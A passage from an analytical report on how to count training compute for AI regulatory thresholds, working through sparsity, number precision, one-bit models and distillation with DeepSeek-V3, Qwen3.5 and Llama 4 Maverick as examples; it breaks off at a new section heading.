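Routing adds little to this total. The router has 256 × 7,168 parameters in each layer, or about 106 million overall, which is 0.3% of the active parameters. Routing could matter much more in other designs. In *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts*, Kladny, Mordig and colleagues (2026) experiment with more than a million tiny experts. At DeepSeek-V3's width, scoring a million experts would take about 7.2 billion multiplications per token in every layer, while the nine experts that process each token in DeepSeek-V3 need only 0.4 billion. Kladny and colleagues avoid most of the scoring by making a shortlist and scoring only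 the experts on it. If a model scored all million experts, counting only the chosen ones would leave out most of the compute spent on routing and experts.

Some models are sparse in a finer pattern, with two of every four neighbouring parameters set to zero so that suitable chips can skip them. Erben and colleagues would count only the non-zero parameters. For a hypothetical model with 300 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, this would halve the total from 1.8 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. Under Casper and colleagues' broader count, the total would stay at 1.8 × 10^25.

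If the chip really skips these multiplications, they don't count, and the lower number is correct. But the hardware-based estimate then needs care. Erben and colleagues advise using the peak speed for this kind of calculation, and the chip maker's advertised figure may include the skipped multiplications.

### What the idle parameters add to capability

A compute total based on active parameters is an accurate count of operations, but it can still be a poor guide to capability. Erben and colleagues observe that sparse designs cut compute while preserving capability. If so, a sparse model is more capable than a dense one with the same compute total.

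Training Llama 3.1 405B took more than 11 times as many operations as training DeepSeek-V3. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests of the two models before fine-tuning, DeepSeek-V3 scored 61.6% to Llama's 49.0% on competition mathematics problems, and 65.2% to 54.9% on a programming test. Llama was slightly better at predicting ordinary text. We can't tell from these results how much sparsity contributed, because the two companies also used different data and training methods.

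Controlled experiments separate the effects better. For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They measured how much more compute a dense model needs than a sparse one to reach the same prediction error. The sparse models' advantage grew as they used a smaller share of their experts and as the compute budget increased.

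To test their predictions, they trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters out of 17.5 billion, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model used less than a seventh of the compute but finished with a lower prediction error and did slightly better on other tests. It used about 3% of its experts for each token, much like DeepSeek-V3.

This pair of models also shows why counting total parameters would not fix the problem. By the rule of six, the dense model took 3.7 × 10^22 operations. The sparse model took 5.1 × 10^21 counting active parameters, and counting total parameters would give 1.05 × 10^23. The two models have about equal ability, but the sparse one appears to have used a seventh of the dense one's compute by the active count and almost three times as much by the total count. Tian and colleagues conclude that neither parameter count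 reliably predicts performance on its own.

The Amazon study *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) reached a similar result with a different method. The researchers trained sparse models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total, and fitted a formula for the models' prediction error. For a fixed number of operations, the error predicted by the formula fell steadily as the share of idle parameters rose from 50% to about 98%, a range that includes DeepSeek-V3's 94.5%.

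By their formula, raising the share of idle parameters from 50% to 95% lowers the error by about 0.115 nats, the usual unit, for a model with 1 billion active parameters and a fixed amount of text. This means the model assigns about 12% more probability, on average, to the token that comes next. If the training text is 20 billion tokens, the half-idle model would need about 2.6 times as much text, and so 2.6 times the compute, to reach the same error. This is less than the sevenfold saving at Ant Group, partly because the comparison here starts from a model that is already sparse.

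Both studies used models far smaller than DeepSeek-V3. Applying the factor of seven to DeepSeek-V3 gives a dense equivalent of about 2.3 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. This figure is only an illustration, because it extends the result to more than 300 times the compute at which Tian and colleagues tested their prediction. Sarkar and colleagues also do not expect the error to keep falling as the idle share approaches 100%.

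Sarkar and colleagues estimate that, on 512 chips, their sparsest design would take 1.7 times as long per operation as their least sparse one, partly because tokens have to move between experts on different chips. A developer who made a model sparser just to lower its reported compute would therefore need more chip time for each operation. An outsider who estimated compute from chip time and assumed the same utilisation for both designs would overestimate the sparsest model's compute by 70%.

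Regulators could multiply each sparse model's total by an estimate of its advantage, but they would need to know the model's design in detail, and the advantage depends on more than sparsity. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that even at fixed compute and sparsity, prediction error depends on how a developer divides the operations between attention and experts. It seems better to count only operations, and to use capability tests for sparse models that fall below the threshold but perform like models above it.

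### A sparser model from 2026

The issue also arises with newer models. A comparison in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) includes Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model's name gives its total and active parameters, 397 billion and 17 billion. The calculation below assumes, for comparison only, that Alibaba used the same number of tokens as DeepSeek, 14.8 trillion.

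| | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 397 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 17 billion |
| Total divided by active | 18 | 23 |
| FLOP for 14.8 trillion tokens, active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| FLOP for 14.8 trillion tokens, total parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP, active parameters | 45 trillion | 98 trillion |

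The ratio of 23 holds whatever the actual number of tokens was. By the rule of six, the Qwen model would need about 98 trillion tokens of pre-training to cross the EU threshold. The largest amount of text in the Commission's worked examples is 36 trillion tokens, which would give this model 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over a third of the threshold.

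## DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours: how low-precision arithmetic changes the total

DeepSeek also published the GPU-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one chip), so we can make a second estimate of its training compute from the hardware. This estimate depends heavily on how many bits the chips used for each number.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts pre-training at 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or 9.59 × 10^9 chip-seconds. Speeds that Zhao and colleagues report imply a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP/s for the H800 with 16-bit numbers, the same as for the H100. With 8-bit numbers the peak is about twice that. At 50% utilisation, which the European Commission assumes in its worked examples, the hardware formula gives:

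- with the 16-bit peak, about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP
- with the 8-bit peak, about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The rule of six gave 3.3 × 10^24, so the first estimate is 44% higher and the second is almost three times as high. At 53% utilisation, the second would cross the EU threshold of 10^25. Yet DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits, so the 8-bit peak seems the right one to use.

### What precision is

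Precision is the number of bits, or binary digits, that a computer uses to store each number. A floating-point number has one bit for its sign, several for its scale and the rest for its digits. DeepSeek's 8-bit format has three bits for the digits, so from 1 up to 2 it has only eight values: 1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on. The software rounds 1.3 to 1.25. The usual 16-bit training format has seven bits for the digits, so it rounds 1.3 to about 1.297.

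Shorter numbers need smaller multiplying circuits, so a chip designer can fit more circuits into the same area. The numbers also take up less memory and move between chips faster. Erben and colleagues give the usual rule that halving the bits in each number doubles the operations per second.

DeepSeek used 8 bits for most of the multiplications by parameters, in both the forward and backward passes. It kept attention, the routers and the components that turn tokens into numbers and back at 16 or 32 bits. It also kept a high-precision copy of the parameters, because a single adjustment to a parameter is often too small to change an 8-bit number.

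### Which utilisation reconciles the estimates

In the reported hours, DeepSeek's chips could have done 9.5 × 10^24 operations at their 16-bit peak speed. The rule-of-six total is 35% of that, or 17% of what the chips could have done at their 8-bit peak. Including attention raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24 operations and the percentages to 39% and 19.5%.

Zhao and colleagues measured almost the same utilisation. Their 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, which they converted to 385 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 38.9% of the 16-bit peak. They used the 16-bit peak even though most of the arithmetic was in 8 bits. Multiplying 385 trillion by the chip-seconds gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

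This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates rest on the same count of operations per token. Engineers usually find a chip's useful speed by timing how many tokens it processes and multiplying by the operations per token, which they calculate from the model's design. Here each chip processed about 1,540 tokens a second. Dividing 385 trillion operations a second by 1,540 gives 250 billion operations per token, the same number Zhao and colleagues give for the model. The agreement therefore confirms only that the hours fit the measured speed. Even the hours may have been calculated rather than recorded, since DeepSeek gives a rate of 180,000 hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly 2.664 million hours.

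Zhao and colleagues also give a utilisation of 43.7% for the same run. This higher figure includes attention comparisons between each token and later ones, which some measuring software counts even though the model doesn't make them. Using 43.7% would raise the total to 4.1 × 10^24. The increase is about 30 billion operations per token, close to the 31 billion calculated for attention from the layer sizes.

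Because the run mixed precisions, its effective peak lies between the 8-bit and 16-bit peaks. If attention made up 12% of the operations and ran in 16 bits, and everything else ran in 8, the combined peak was about 1,770 trillion FLOP/s. On that assumption, DeepSeek reached about 22% of the peak, well below the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs. This doesn't necessarily indicate poor engineering, because when arithmetic gets faster but memory and networks do not, chips spend a larger share of their time waiting. An estimate that combines the 8-bit peak with the usual utilization of 40% or 50% will therefore tend to be too high.

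Utilisation also varies between phases. The later training on long texts took 119,000 GPU-hours. If that phase used 1.05 × 10^23 operations, as estimated earlier, the GPUs averaged only about 25% of their 16-bit peak.

### Errors in the hardware formula

The table applies different peaks and utilisations to the same 2.664 million hours.

| Peak speed | Utilisation entered | Result in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
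| 16-bit | 38.9%, as reported | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 19.5%, the equivalent | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 38.9%, wrongly paired | 7.4 × 10^24 |
| 16-bit | 90%, time busy | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 90%, time busy | 1.7 × 10^25 |

Either peak gives the right answer if utilisation is measured as a share of that same peak. The European Commission does not say which precision the peak should refer to. In one of its examples, a language model with a billion parameters is trained for 370,000 hours on H100s. The Commission uses the chip's 16-bit peak without mentioning the model's precision and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the developer had trained in 8 bits and still reached 50% of the 8-bit peak, the total would be 1.3 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues tell developers to use the peak for the format they trained in. When jobs in different formats share a chip, they recommend the peak for the smallest format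 and accept that this may overestimate the total.

Advertised speeds can cause a similar error because some companies quote them for sparse calculations, as Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) explains. If the chip skips half of the multiplications, its advertised 16-bit speed can be 1,978 trillion operations per second instead of 989 trillion. The ordinary 8-bit speed is also 1,978 trillion, so a reader can't tell from the number alone which speed is being quoted.

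The 90% in the table comes from mistaking the share of time the chips were busy for their utilisation. The European Commission asks for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation", and monitoring software often uses "GPU utilisation" for the share of time that a chip is running anything at all. According to Zhao and colleagues, one training step took 19.9 seconds, and the chips spent about 2.1 seconds of it waiting for each other. If they were busy the rest of the time, that share is about 90%. But they weren't doing only arithmetic, since each chip used up to 20 of its processing units to exchange data with other chips. With the 8-bit peak, this mistake would make DeepSeek-V3's total 4.6 times too high and put it above the EU threshold.

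Recomputation causes a smaller error. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* distinguishes model utilisation, which includes only the operations the model needs, from hardware utilisation, which includes every operation the chip performs. A developer who recomputes the whole forward pass does 8 operations for every 6 the model needs, so a hardware utilisation of 40% means a model utilisation of 30%. The figure to use is 30% under the Commission's rule, which excludes recomputation, and 40% under Casper and colleagues' broader count.

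DeepSeek recomputed only some steps that took little compute, such as those that expand attention's compressed lists of numbers. Judging by the layer sizes, this probably added about 7 billion operations per token, or just under 3%. Full recomputation would have raised the rule-of-six total from 3.3 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^24 operations. Leaving recomputation out seems right for a rule that uses compute to predict capability, because two developers could otherwise report different totals for identical models if one had less memory. But counting it would be easier for the developer, who would not have to separate it from the rest of the chips' work.

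The GPU-hours also set an upper limit on the compute, whatever the utilisation. All of DeepSeek-V3's training, including the later phases, took 2.788 million GPU-hours. In that time, the chips could have done at most 9.9 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, just below the EU threshold, or about 2.0 × 10^25 in 8-bit. So someone who knew only the GPU-hours and the type of chip could not rule out a total above the threshold.

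### Equal counting and weighting by bits

The argument for counting every operation equally, as the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum do, is that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. The Forum acknowledges that operations at different precisions can require different amounts of work from the hardware.

US export controls score each chip on its "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies its speed by the number of bits used in the arithmetic. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post from a data-centre company, gives Nvidia's H200 chip a 16-bit speed of 989.5 trillion FLOP/s and a TPP of 15,832 (989.5 × 16). AMD's MI325X, at 1,300 trillion FLOP/s, scores 20,800 (1,300 × 16). Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), officials review applications to export chips to China case by case if the TPP is below 21,000 and the chips meet other conditions.

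Multiplying by the number of bits stops a chip from scoring higher because its maker quotes a lower precision. If the H200 is twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16, its score is 1,979 × 8, which is again 15,832. This method makes sense for export controls, because the government wants to limit powerful hardware and cannot know which precision a buyer will use. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, similarly notes in a blog post that one 16-bit operation is not the same as eight 2-bit operations.

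The export rules apply this weighting to chips, not to training runs. If a regulator extended it to training and counted a 16-bit operation as one, an 8-bit operation would count as half. If 12% of DeepSeek-V3's training operations were in 16 bits, its total would fall from 3.7 × 10^24 to about 2.1 × 10^24. The weighted total would better measure how much hardware the developer used. It would also make chip-hours easier to interpret, because the upper limit they imply for DeepSeek-V3 would be 9.9 × 10^24 whatever the precision.

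The drawback of weighting is that developers could lower their totals by changing the number format. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 16 bits and then switches to 8 bits. The weighted total falls to 7.5 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, even if the finished model is nearly as good. The developer could instead use the saved chip time for more training and get a more capable model with the same weighted total as the original plan. If all operations counted equally, the extra training would raise the total. Which rule predicts capability better depends on how much capability a model loses at lower precision.

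### How much lower precision costs a model

Erben and colleagues write that, for the same number of operations, a model trained in 32 bits performs "only marginally better" than one trained in 16. They do not cite an experiment for this, and their example does not go below 16 bits.

To test the step from 16 to 8 bits, DeepSeek trained two mixture-of-experts models at both precisions, one with about 16 billion total parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with about 230 billion on roughly 0.9 trillion. Each model's design and amount of training text stayed the same, so its two runs used practically the same number of operations. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the relative difference in prediction error as less than 0.25%, which DeepSeek considers well within the normal randomness of training.

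Assuming the prediction error was about 2 nats, DeepSeek's 0.25% gap is 0.005 nats. In the Amazon experiments on sparse models, making up for 0.115 nats took 2.6 times as much text. At that rate, closing DeepSeek's gap would take roughly 4% more text, and so roughly 4% more compute. The true figure could be higher for larger models, because each additional token usually helps less than the one before, but it would have to be far higher to justify counting an 8-bit operation as only half of a 16-bit one.

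But the result depended on careful engineering. DeepSeek found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits when adding up products of 8-bit numbers. In a test that added 4,096 products at a time, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. The engineers moved each running sum to 32-bit arithmetic after every 128 products. They also gave small groups of numbers their own scale, so that one unusually large value would not cause many others to be rounded to zero. These corrections take only a few extra operations for every 256 ordinary ones.

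When the engineers tried coarser groups for part of the backward pass, training failed for a model with 16 billion parameters, even though that run used as many bits as the successful ones and had a similar design. Erben and colleagues' claim therefore seems sound for 8-bit training if the developer controls rounding errors, but it does not hold for low-precision arithmetic in general.

DeepSeek's tests are also weak evidence about 4-bit training, which Nvidia has since experimented with. A 4-bit number has at most 16 possible values, so rounding is much cruder. To test equal counting here, one could train the same model in 4 and 16 bits and measure how much extra compute the 4-bit version needs to reach the same error. Equal counting is still a good approximation if the 4-bit version needs 10% more compute, but weighting by bits is more accurate if it needs four times as much. Getting the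 precision wrong can also cause larger errors in hardware-based estimates when 4-bit speeds are involved. If the peak speed doubles with each halving of the bits, using the 4-bit peak for a 16-bit run makes the total four times too high.

### One-bit models and the 0.16 coefficient

Erben and colleagues also discuss BitNet, a type of model in which each parameter takes up one bit during calculations and so has only two possible values, such as +1 and −1. Multiplying a number by +1 or −1 either leaves it unchanged or reverses its sign. They suggest that the 6 in the rule of six could fall to as little as 0.16 for large models of this kind.

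This coefficient is based on energy use. At 30 billion parameters, multiplications and additions take about 38 times as much energy in an ordinary 16-bit model as in BitNet (7.66 versus 0.20). Dividing 6 by 38 gives the coefficient of 0.16.

Low-precision operations still count toward the total. In the forward pass, a one-bit parameter removes the multiplication and leaves one addition. The same is true when the backward pass sends the error back to the previous layer. But to work out how each parameter should change, the software has to multiply the layer's input by the error. Neither is a one-bit number, so this step still takes a multiplication and an addition. The total is about 4 operations per parameter per token, or 25 times the suggested coefficient. If the chip has no special circuits for one-bit parameters and does the ordinary multiplications anyway, the total is still 6.

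The 0.16 coefficient also conflicts with Erben and colleagues' own advice in the next sentence, where they tell developers to calculate the "actual operations performed". In their footnote, they describe the new formula as one for inference, or running a finished model. Inference needs only forward passes, so the calculation should have started from 2 instead of 6. Energy use is also an unstable basis for a count, because the savings they quote range from 8.8 to 38.8 times, which would give coefficients between 0.68 and 0.15.

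The choice could decide whether a large one-bit model falls under the EU's stricter rules. For a hypothetical model with 300 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the totals would be:

- with a coefficient of 6, 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP
- with a coefficient of 4, 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP
- with a coefficient of 0.16, 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The first two are above the EU threshold, and the third is about one-fourteenth of it. A regulator who wanted to measure energy could reasonably use the third, but would need a different threshold.

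The wording of the EU threshold is also a problem for one-bit models, because it covers only floating-point operations. The California and New York thresholds also include integer operations. If a developer stored the numbers passing through a one-bit model as integers, it could argue that the forward pass contains almost no floating-point operations. The European Commission would probably reject that argument, since it wants all operations to count equally, but its instruction mentions only differences in floating-point precision.

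## Llama 4: whether a student model inherits its teacher's compute

Sparsity and precision affect how to count the operations in a model's own training run. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model, usually a larger one, so a developer also has to decide whether to count operations inside the teacher towards the student's total.

Counting the teacher's compute could put Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, over the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Maverick's own training probably took about a fifth of the threshold, and a full training run for its teacher, Llama 4 Behemoth, would have taken about five times the threshold. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Maverick has 17 billion active parameters out of 400 billion, Behemoth had 288 billion out of nearly 2 trillion, and Meta was still training Behemoth when Maverick came out. *The Llama 4 Herd*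 (2026), a later compilation of specifications, lists Behemoth only as a "previewed" model. Lockwood writes in *llama 4*, a page on a personal website, that Meta abandoned Behemoth because it performed poorly.

### How a student learns from probabilities

In ordinary pre-training, the text supplies one correct token at each position. If a sentence reads "she poured milk into her tea", the software checks only how much probability the model gave to "tea". A teacher model provides more information because it gives a probability for every possible token. It might give 45% to "coffee", 35% to "tea" and 10% to "cup", and spread the rest over thousands of others. The student then learns that "coffee" was also a good guess and that "bicycle" was not.

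Training on these probabilities takes three steps:

1. The teacher and the student each run a forward pass on the same text and output a probability for every possible next token.
2. For each possible token, the software multiplies the teacher's probability by the negative logarithm of the student's. The sum is the student's error, which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.
3. A backward pass through the student shows how to adjust its parameters. The student's error does not change the teacher.

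Developers can combine this with ordinary training:

error = (1 − λ) × ordinary error + λ × distillation error

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and Meta varied the balance during training. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) set λ to 1 in its main experiments, so the students learned only from the teacher.

### Three costs

Busbridge and colleagues also give a formula for the compute. With the usual approximation of 2 operations per parameter in a forward pass, it becomes:

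total ≈ 6 × student parameters × student tokens
+ 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens
+ 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens

The compute for distillation can include the student's training, the teacher's forward passes over the student's text, and the teacher's own training. Busbridge and colleagues leave out the teacher's training when the teacher already exists, and the forward passes when the developer can store the teacher's output probabilities and reuse them for many students.

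According to Meta's model card for the released Llama 4 models, Maverick was pre-trained on about 22 trillion tokens. Meta's announcement gives no separate count for Behemoth, only an "overall data mixture" of more than 30 trillion tokens, so the calculations here assume 30 trillion for Behemoth. They leave out the compute for attention and later fine-tuning.

| Cost | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
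| Maverick's own training | 6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Behemoth's passes over Maverick's text | 2 × 288 billion × 22 trillion | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Behemoth's own training | 6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10^25 |

Maverick's own training is far below the EU threshold, but adding all of Behemoth's passes brings the total to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. An error within the European Commission's 30% margin would not bring that total below the threshold. The result also doesn't depend much on the exact number of tokens, since Maverick would cross the threshold at about 15 trillion tokens with the passes included and about 98 trillion without them.

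The figure for Behemoth's training is plausible. Meta reports using 32,000 chips at 390 trillion FLOP/s each, and at that rate 5.2 × 10^25 operations would take about 48 days. This shows that Meta could have done the training in a reasonable time, but it doesn't confirm that Meta did.

### When the teacher and student share a forward pass

Meta trained Maverick by codistillation, in which the student learns while the teacher is still training. Behemoth's own training already required a forward pass on each batch of text, and the resulting probabilities could also serve as Maverick's targets. Meta doesn't describe the arrangement in this much detail, but says that codistillation "amortizes" the compute used in the forward passes for most of Maverick's training data. For additional data, Meta ran Behemoth separately to produce the targets.

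If "most" means more than half, Meta ran fewer than 11 trillion tokens through Behemoth solely to train Maverick. Those passes took less than 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding them to Maverick's own training gives at most 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold. Maverick therefore stays below the threshold unless the passes it shares with Behemoth's training are also counted toward Maverick.

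An outsider can't calculate the exact total because Meta hasn't published how much of the data needed special passes. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a summary of the release, lists the distillation details as undisclosed.

### What the European rules leave out

The European Commission's annex excludes compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation", so Behemoth's 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP does not count towards Maverick. But the annex does not mention the compute used to run the teacher to produce the student's training targets. The Commission counts forward passes that generate private synthetic data, but it does not say whether a teacher's probabilities are synthetic data.

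Meta could argue that the teacher's probabilities are not synthetic data, because people may have written the text and the teacher only adds labels to it. However, the probabilities are a model's outputs, and the student trains on them. Even if they are not synthetic data, the Commission's general rule covers all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and the exclusion mentions only the parent's training. The teacher's forward passes that produce the probabilities therefore seem to count.

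Meta has a better argument because it used codistillation. The shared passes were part of Behemoth's training, so they are literally compute used to train a parent model. A regulator could reply that the passes also produced Maverick's targets, and that the annex doesn't stop one operation from counting towards two models. For example, under another paragraph, developers who build on existing parameters include the compute that went into them, even if several models use the same parameters.

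The regulator's reading seems better. Under Meta's reading, two companies could train identical students from identical teachers and report different totals only because one trained its student alongside the teacher and the other waited until the teacher was finished. But Meta's reading is closer to the wording of the exclusion, so the Commission should address codistillation directly.

The exclusion also applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". This probably refers to a model that learns from an earlier version of itself. Taken literally, the clause would let a developer leave out much of the compute from the model's own training, but the annex also says to include any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. That instruction should presumably take priority.

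### Other answers to the same question

Erben and colleagues count only the forward passes of a teacher that is frozen, meaning that it no longer learns. They also count the teacher's training when two models depend on each other to improve, as in some image generators. Behemoth fits neither case, because it was still learning but Meta doesn't say that it learned from Maverick. Counting only Behemoth's forward passes, as for a frozen teacher, would put Maverick's total at 1.5 × 10^25.

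Erben and colleagues' treatment of distillation is also hard to reconcile with their own two-question test, which excludes material that other developers could reuse. A frozen teacher's probabilities for a fixed text do not depend on the student, so a developer can store them for other students, as Busbridge and colleagues do in one of their scenarios. Under the test, these probabilities look more like a reusable dataset, but Erben and colleagues list them among the things to count. They do acknowledge that distillation needs "specialised consideration".

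They leave out the compute used to train a frozen teacher because, they argue, even complete records would provide no reliable way to convert a student's improvement into a share of that compute. Casper and colleagues would include all of it when the same developer made both models. They call leaving it out a "distillation loophole" because a company could train a large teacher and then report only the small student's compute.

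Casper and colleagues write that the European Commission also supports counting teacher models, but they cite the consultation draft, and the final guidelines exclude the teacher's training. If they read the draft correctly, the Commission changed its position before July 2025. It also changed the criterion for a general-purpose model, which was 10^22 FLOP in the draft, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions, and is 10^23 FLOP in the final guidelines.

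Epoch AI writes that current policies typically count only the student's run. This fits a narrow reading of the American laws but is too strong for the EU guidelines. Epoch AI's own estimates cover pre-training and post-training but leave out other uses of compute, such as generating synthetic data. A reader who uses such estimates to compare Maverick with other models will probably see only the student's compute.

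| What counts towards Maverick | Total in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Its own training only | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Also the passes run specially for it | Up to 8.6 × 10^24 |
| Also the shared passes, as under the inference rule of Erben and colleagues | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Its own training, all of Behemoth's, and the special passes, as under Casper and colleagues | 5.4 × 10^25 to 6.0 × 10^25 |

The last row counts each shared pass once, as part of Behemoth's training. Adding all three compute figures would count those passes twice and give 6.7 × 10^25. Every total in the table is below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York.

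The exclusion would matter less if the EU AI Act applied to the teacher directly. In its consultation draft, the European Commission (2025) quotes a recital that exempts models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always have to meet the relevant obligations. Meta used Behemoth to make a product, so there is a case for covering it even though Meta never released it. But a regulator would have to know that such a model existed before it could apply the Act.

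### Distillation through generated text

A developer can also use the teacher to generate complete answers and train the student on them as ordinary text. This text includes the teacher's working but not the probabilities of the tokens the teacher didn't choose. DeepSeek used this method to make smaller versions of R1, a model it had trained to reason through problems step by step.

Training a student on a teacher's answers can take very little compute, even including the compute used to generate them. Suppose a teacher with 37 billion active parameters, the same number as DeepSeek-V3, writes 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each. Generating these 4 billion tokens takes about 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP. Training a dense student with 70 billion parameters on them once takes another 1.7 × 10^21. The total of 2.0 × 10^21 is less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute. Even if the teacher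 had written ten times as many answers and most were discarded, the total would still be very small compared with that pre-training compute.

Counting the compute used to generate the text therefore makes almost no difference to the total here. The total could reflect what the student gained from R1 only if it included the compute used to train R1 or the base model that the student started from.

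Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 as an example, because it learned partly from R1. They object that the widely quoted training cost of $6 million leaves out R1, making the project look far cheaper than it was. The omitted compute may be smaller than this suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a related model, used about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training. If V3's teacher started from the same base model as V3 and needed a similar amount of reinforcement learning, counting that compute would raise the rule-of-six total from 3.3 × 10^24 to about 4.0 × 10^24. The increase would be larger if the teacher started from a different base model.

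### New York's abandoned clause

New York's original law would have covered some student models regardless of how much compute their own training used. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a model counted as a frontier model if it was made from another frontier model through "knowledge distillation" and the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Knowledge distillation meant training a smaller model on a larger model "or its output", so it included training on generated text as well as on probabilities. The smaller model also had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one.

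The governor signed this version in December 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The March 2026 amendments removed the clause before it took effect.

Even the original clause would not have covered either kind of distillation. On the assumed token count, Behemoth's training took fewer than 10^26 operations, so Behemoth wasn't a frontier model and distilling from it couldn't have brought Maverick under the law. The text example would have fallen short of the $5 million cost condition. At Meta's speed of 390 trillion FLOP/s per chip, 2.0 × 10^21 operations take about 1,400 chip-hours, which cost less than $3,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train, but not by enough to bring the cost near $5 million.

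The clause would mainly have covered companies that distilled very large models at great expense. The law might well have applied to these companies already because of the teacher model, but the clause would have extended it to the student, which could be the only model they sold.

### Learning from another company's model

Many developers can use a strong model only through its owner's interface, which charges by the token and usually returns text instead of full probabilities. A developer that trains a student this way knows how many tokens it bought, but often doesn't know the teacher's size or training compute.

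If only the teacher's forward passes are counted, a wrong guess about its size may barely change the student's total. Suppose a company spends $1 million on teacher output at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, which buys 100 billion tokens. Generating them takes 4 × 10^21 FLOP if the teacher has 20 billion active parameters and 10^23 if it has 500 billion. The second figure is 25 times the first but still only 1% of the EU threshold. A developer close to the threshold could therefore guess badly about the teacher's size and still report a total within 30% of the correct one.

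It is harder to decide whether to count the teacher's training. Casper and colleagues would count what a developer buys as well as what it does itself, which seems to cover the purchased answers but not all of the provider's training. If so, a company that trained its own teacher would report far more compute than one that rented an equally good teacher, even if the students were identical. Erben and colleagues warn against such artificial distinctions between synthetic data a company generates itself and data it buys. The European Commission leaves out all teacher training, which treats the two companies alike.

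### How much a student gains

Whether the exclusion is harmless depends on how much more capable a distilled student is than an ordinary model with the same training compute. Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for the student's prediction error. When a suitable teacher already existed, distillation gave a lower error than ordinary training with the same student compute, until that compute reached a limit that rose with the student's size. Beyond that limit, ordinary training did at least as well.

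When they also counted the teacher's training, distillation always gave a higher error than ordinary training with the same total compute. A developer who has no teacher and wants only one model therefore wastes compute by making a teacher first. But under the EU exclusion, doing so could reduce the reported total. A developer near the threshold might use the extra compute to stay below it, the behaviour Casper and colleagues worry about. The problem is smaller if the developer also wants to sell the teacher or train several students, because distillation can then save compute overall.

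The experiments also give a reason against adding all of the teacher's compute to the student's. A student's error depended on the teacher only through the teacher's own prediction error, so two teachers with the same error taught equally well even if one had taken much more compute to train. A better teacher could produce a worse student if the student was too weak to imitate it. Under Casper and colleagues' rule, doubling Behemoth's training compute would have nearly doubled Maverick's total without necessarily improving Maverick.

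These results may not carry over to Llama 4, because Busbridge and colleagues used much smaller models and only English text. Maverick was also trained on about 1,300 tokens per active parameter, while the usual rule of thumb for minimizing error with a fixed amount of compute is about 20. Ordinary training tends to catch up with distillation when there is that much text. But Meta reports "substantial quality improvements" from codistillation, though it hasn't published a comparison. It also says Maverick matched DeepSeek-V3 on reasoning and coding. If so, Maverick used about a third less direct training compute to do it, but the two companies' data and methods differed in many other ways.

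Older estimates of the savings vary widely, partly because they compare different things. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of its teacher's training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. The second comparison is more useful for setting a threshold because it shows how much ordinary training the distillation replaced.

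### Proposals for a different threshold

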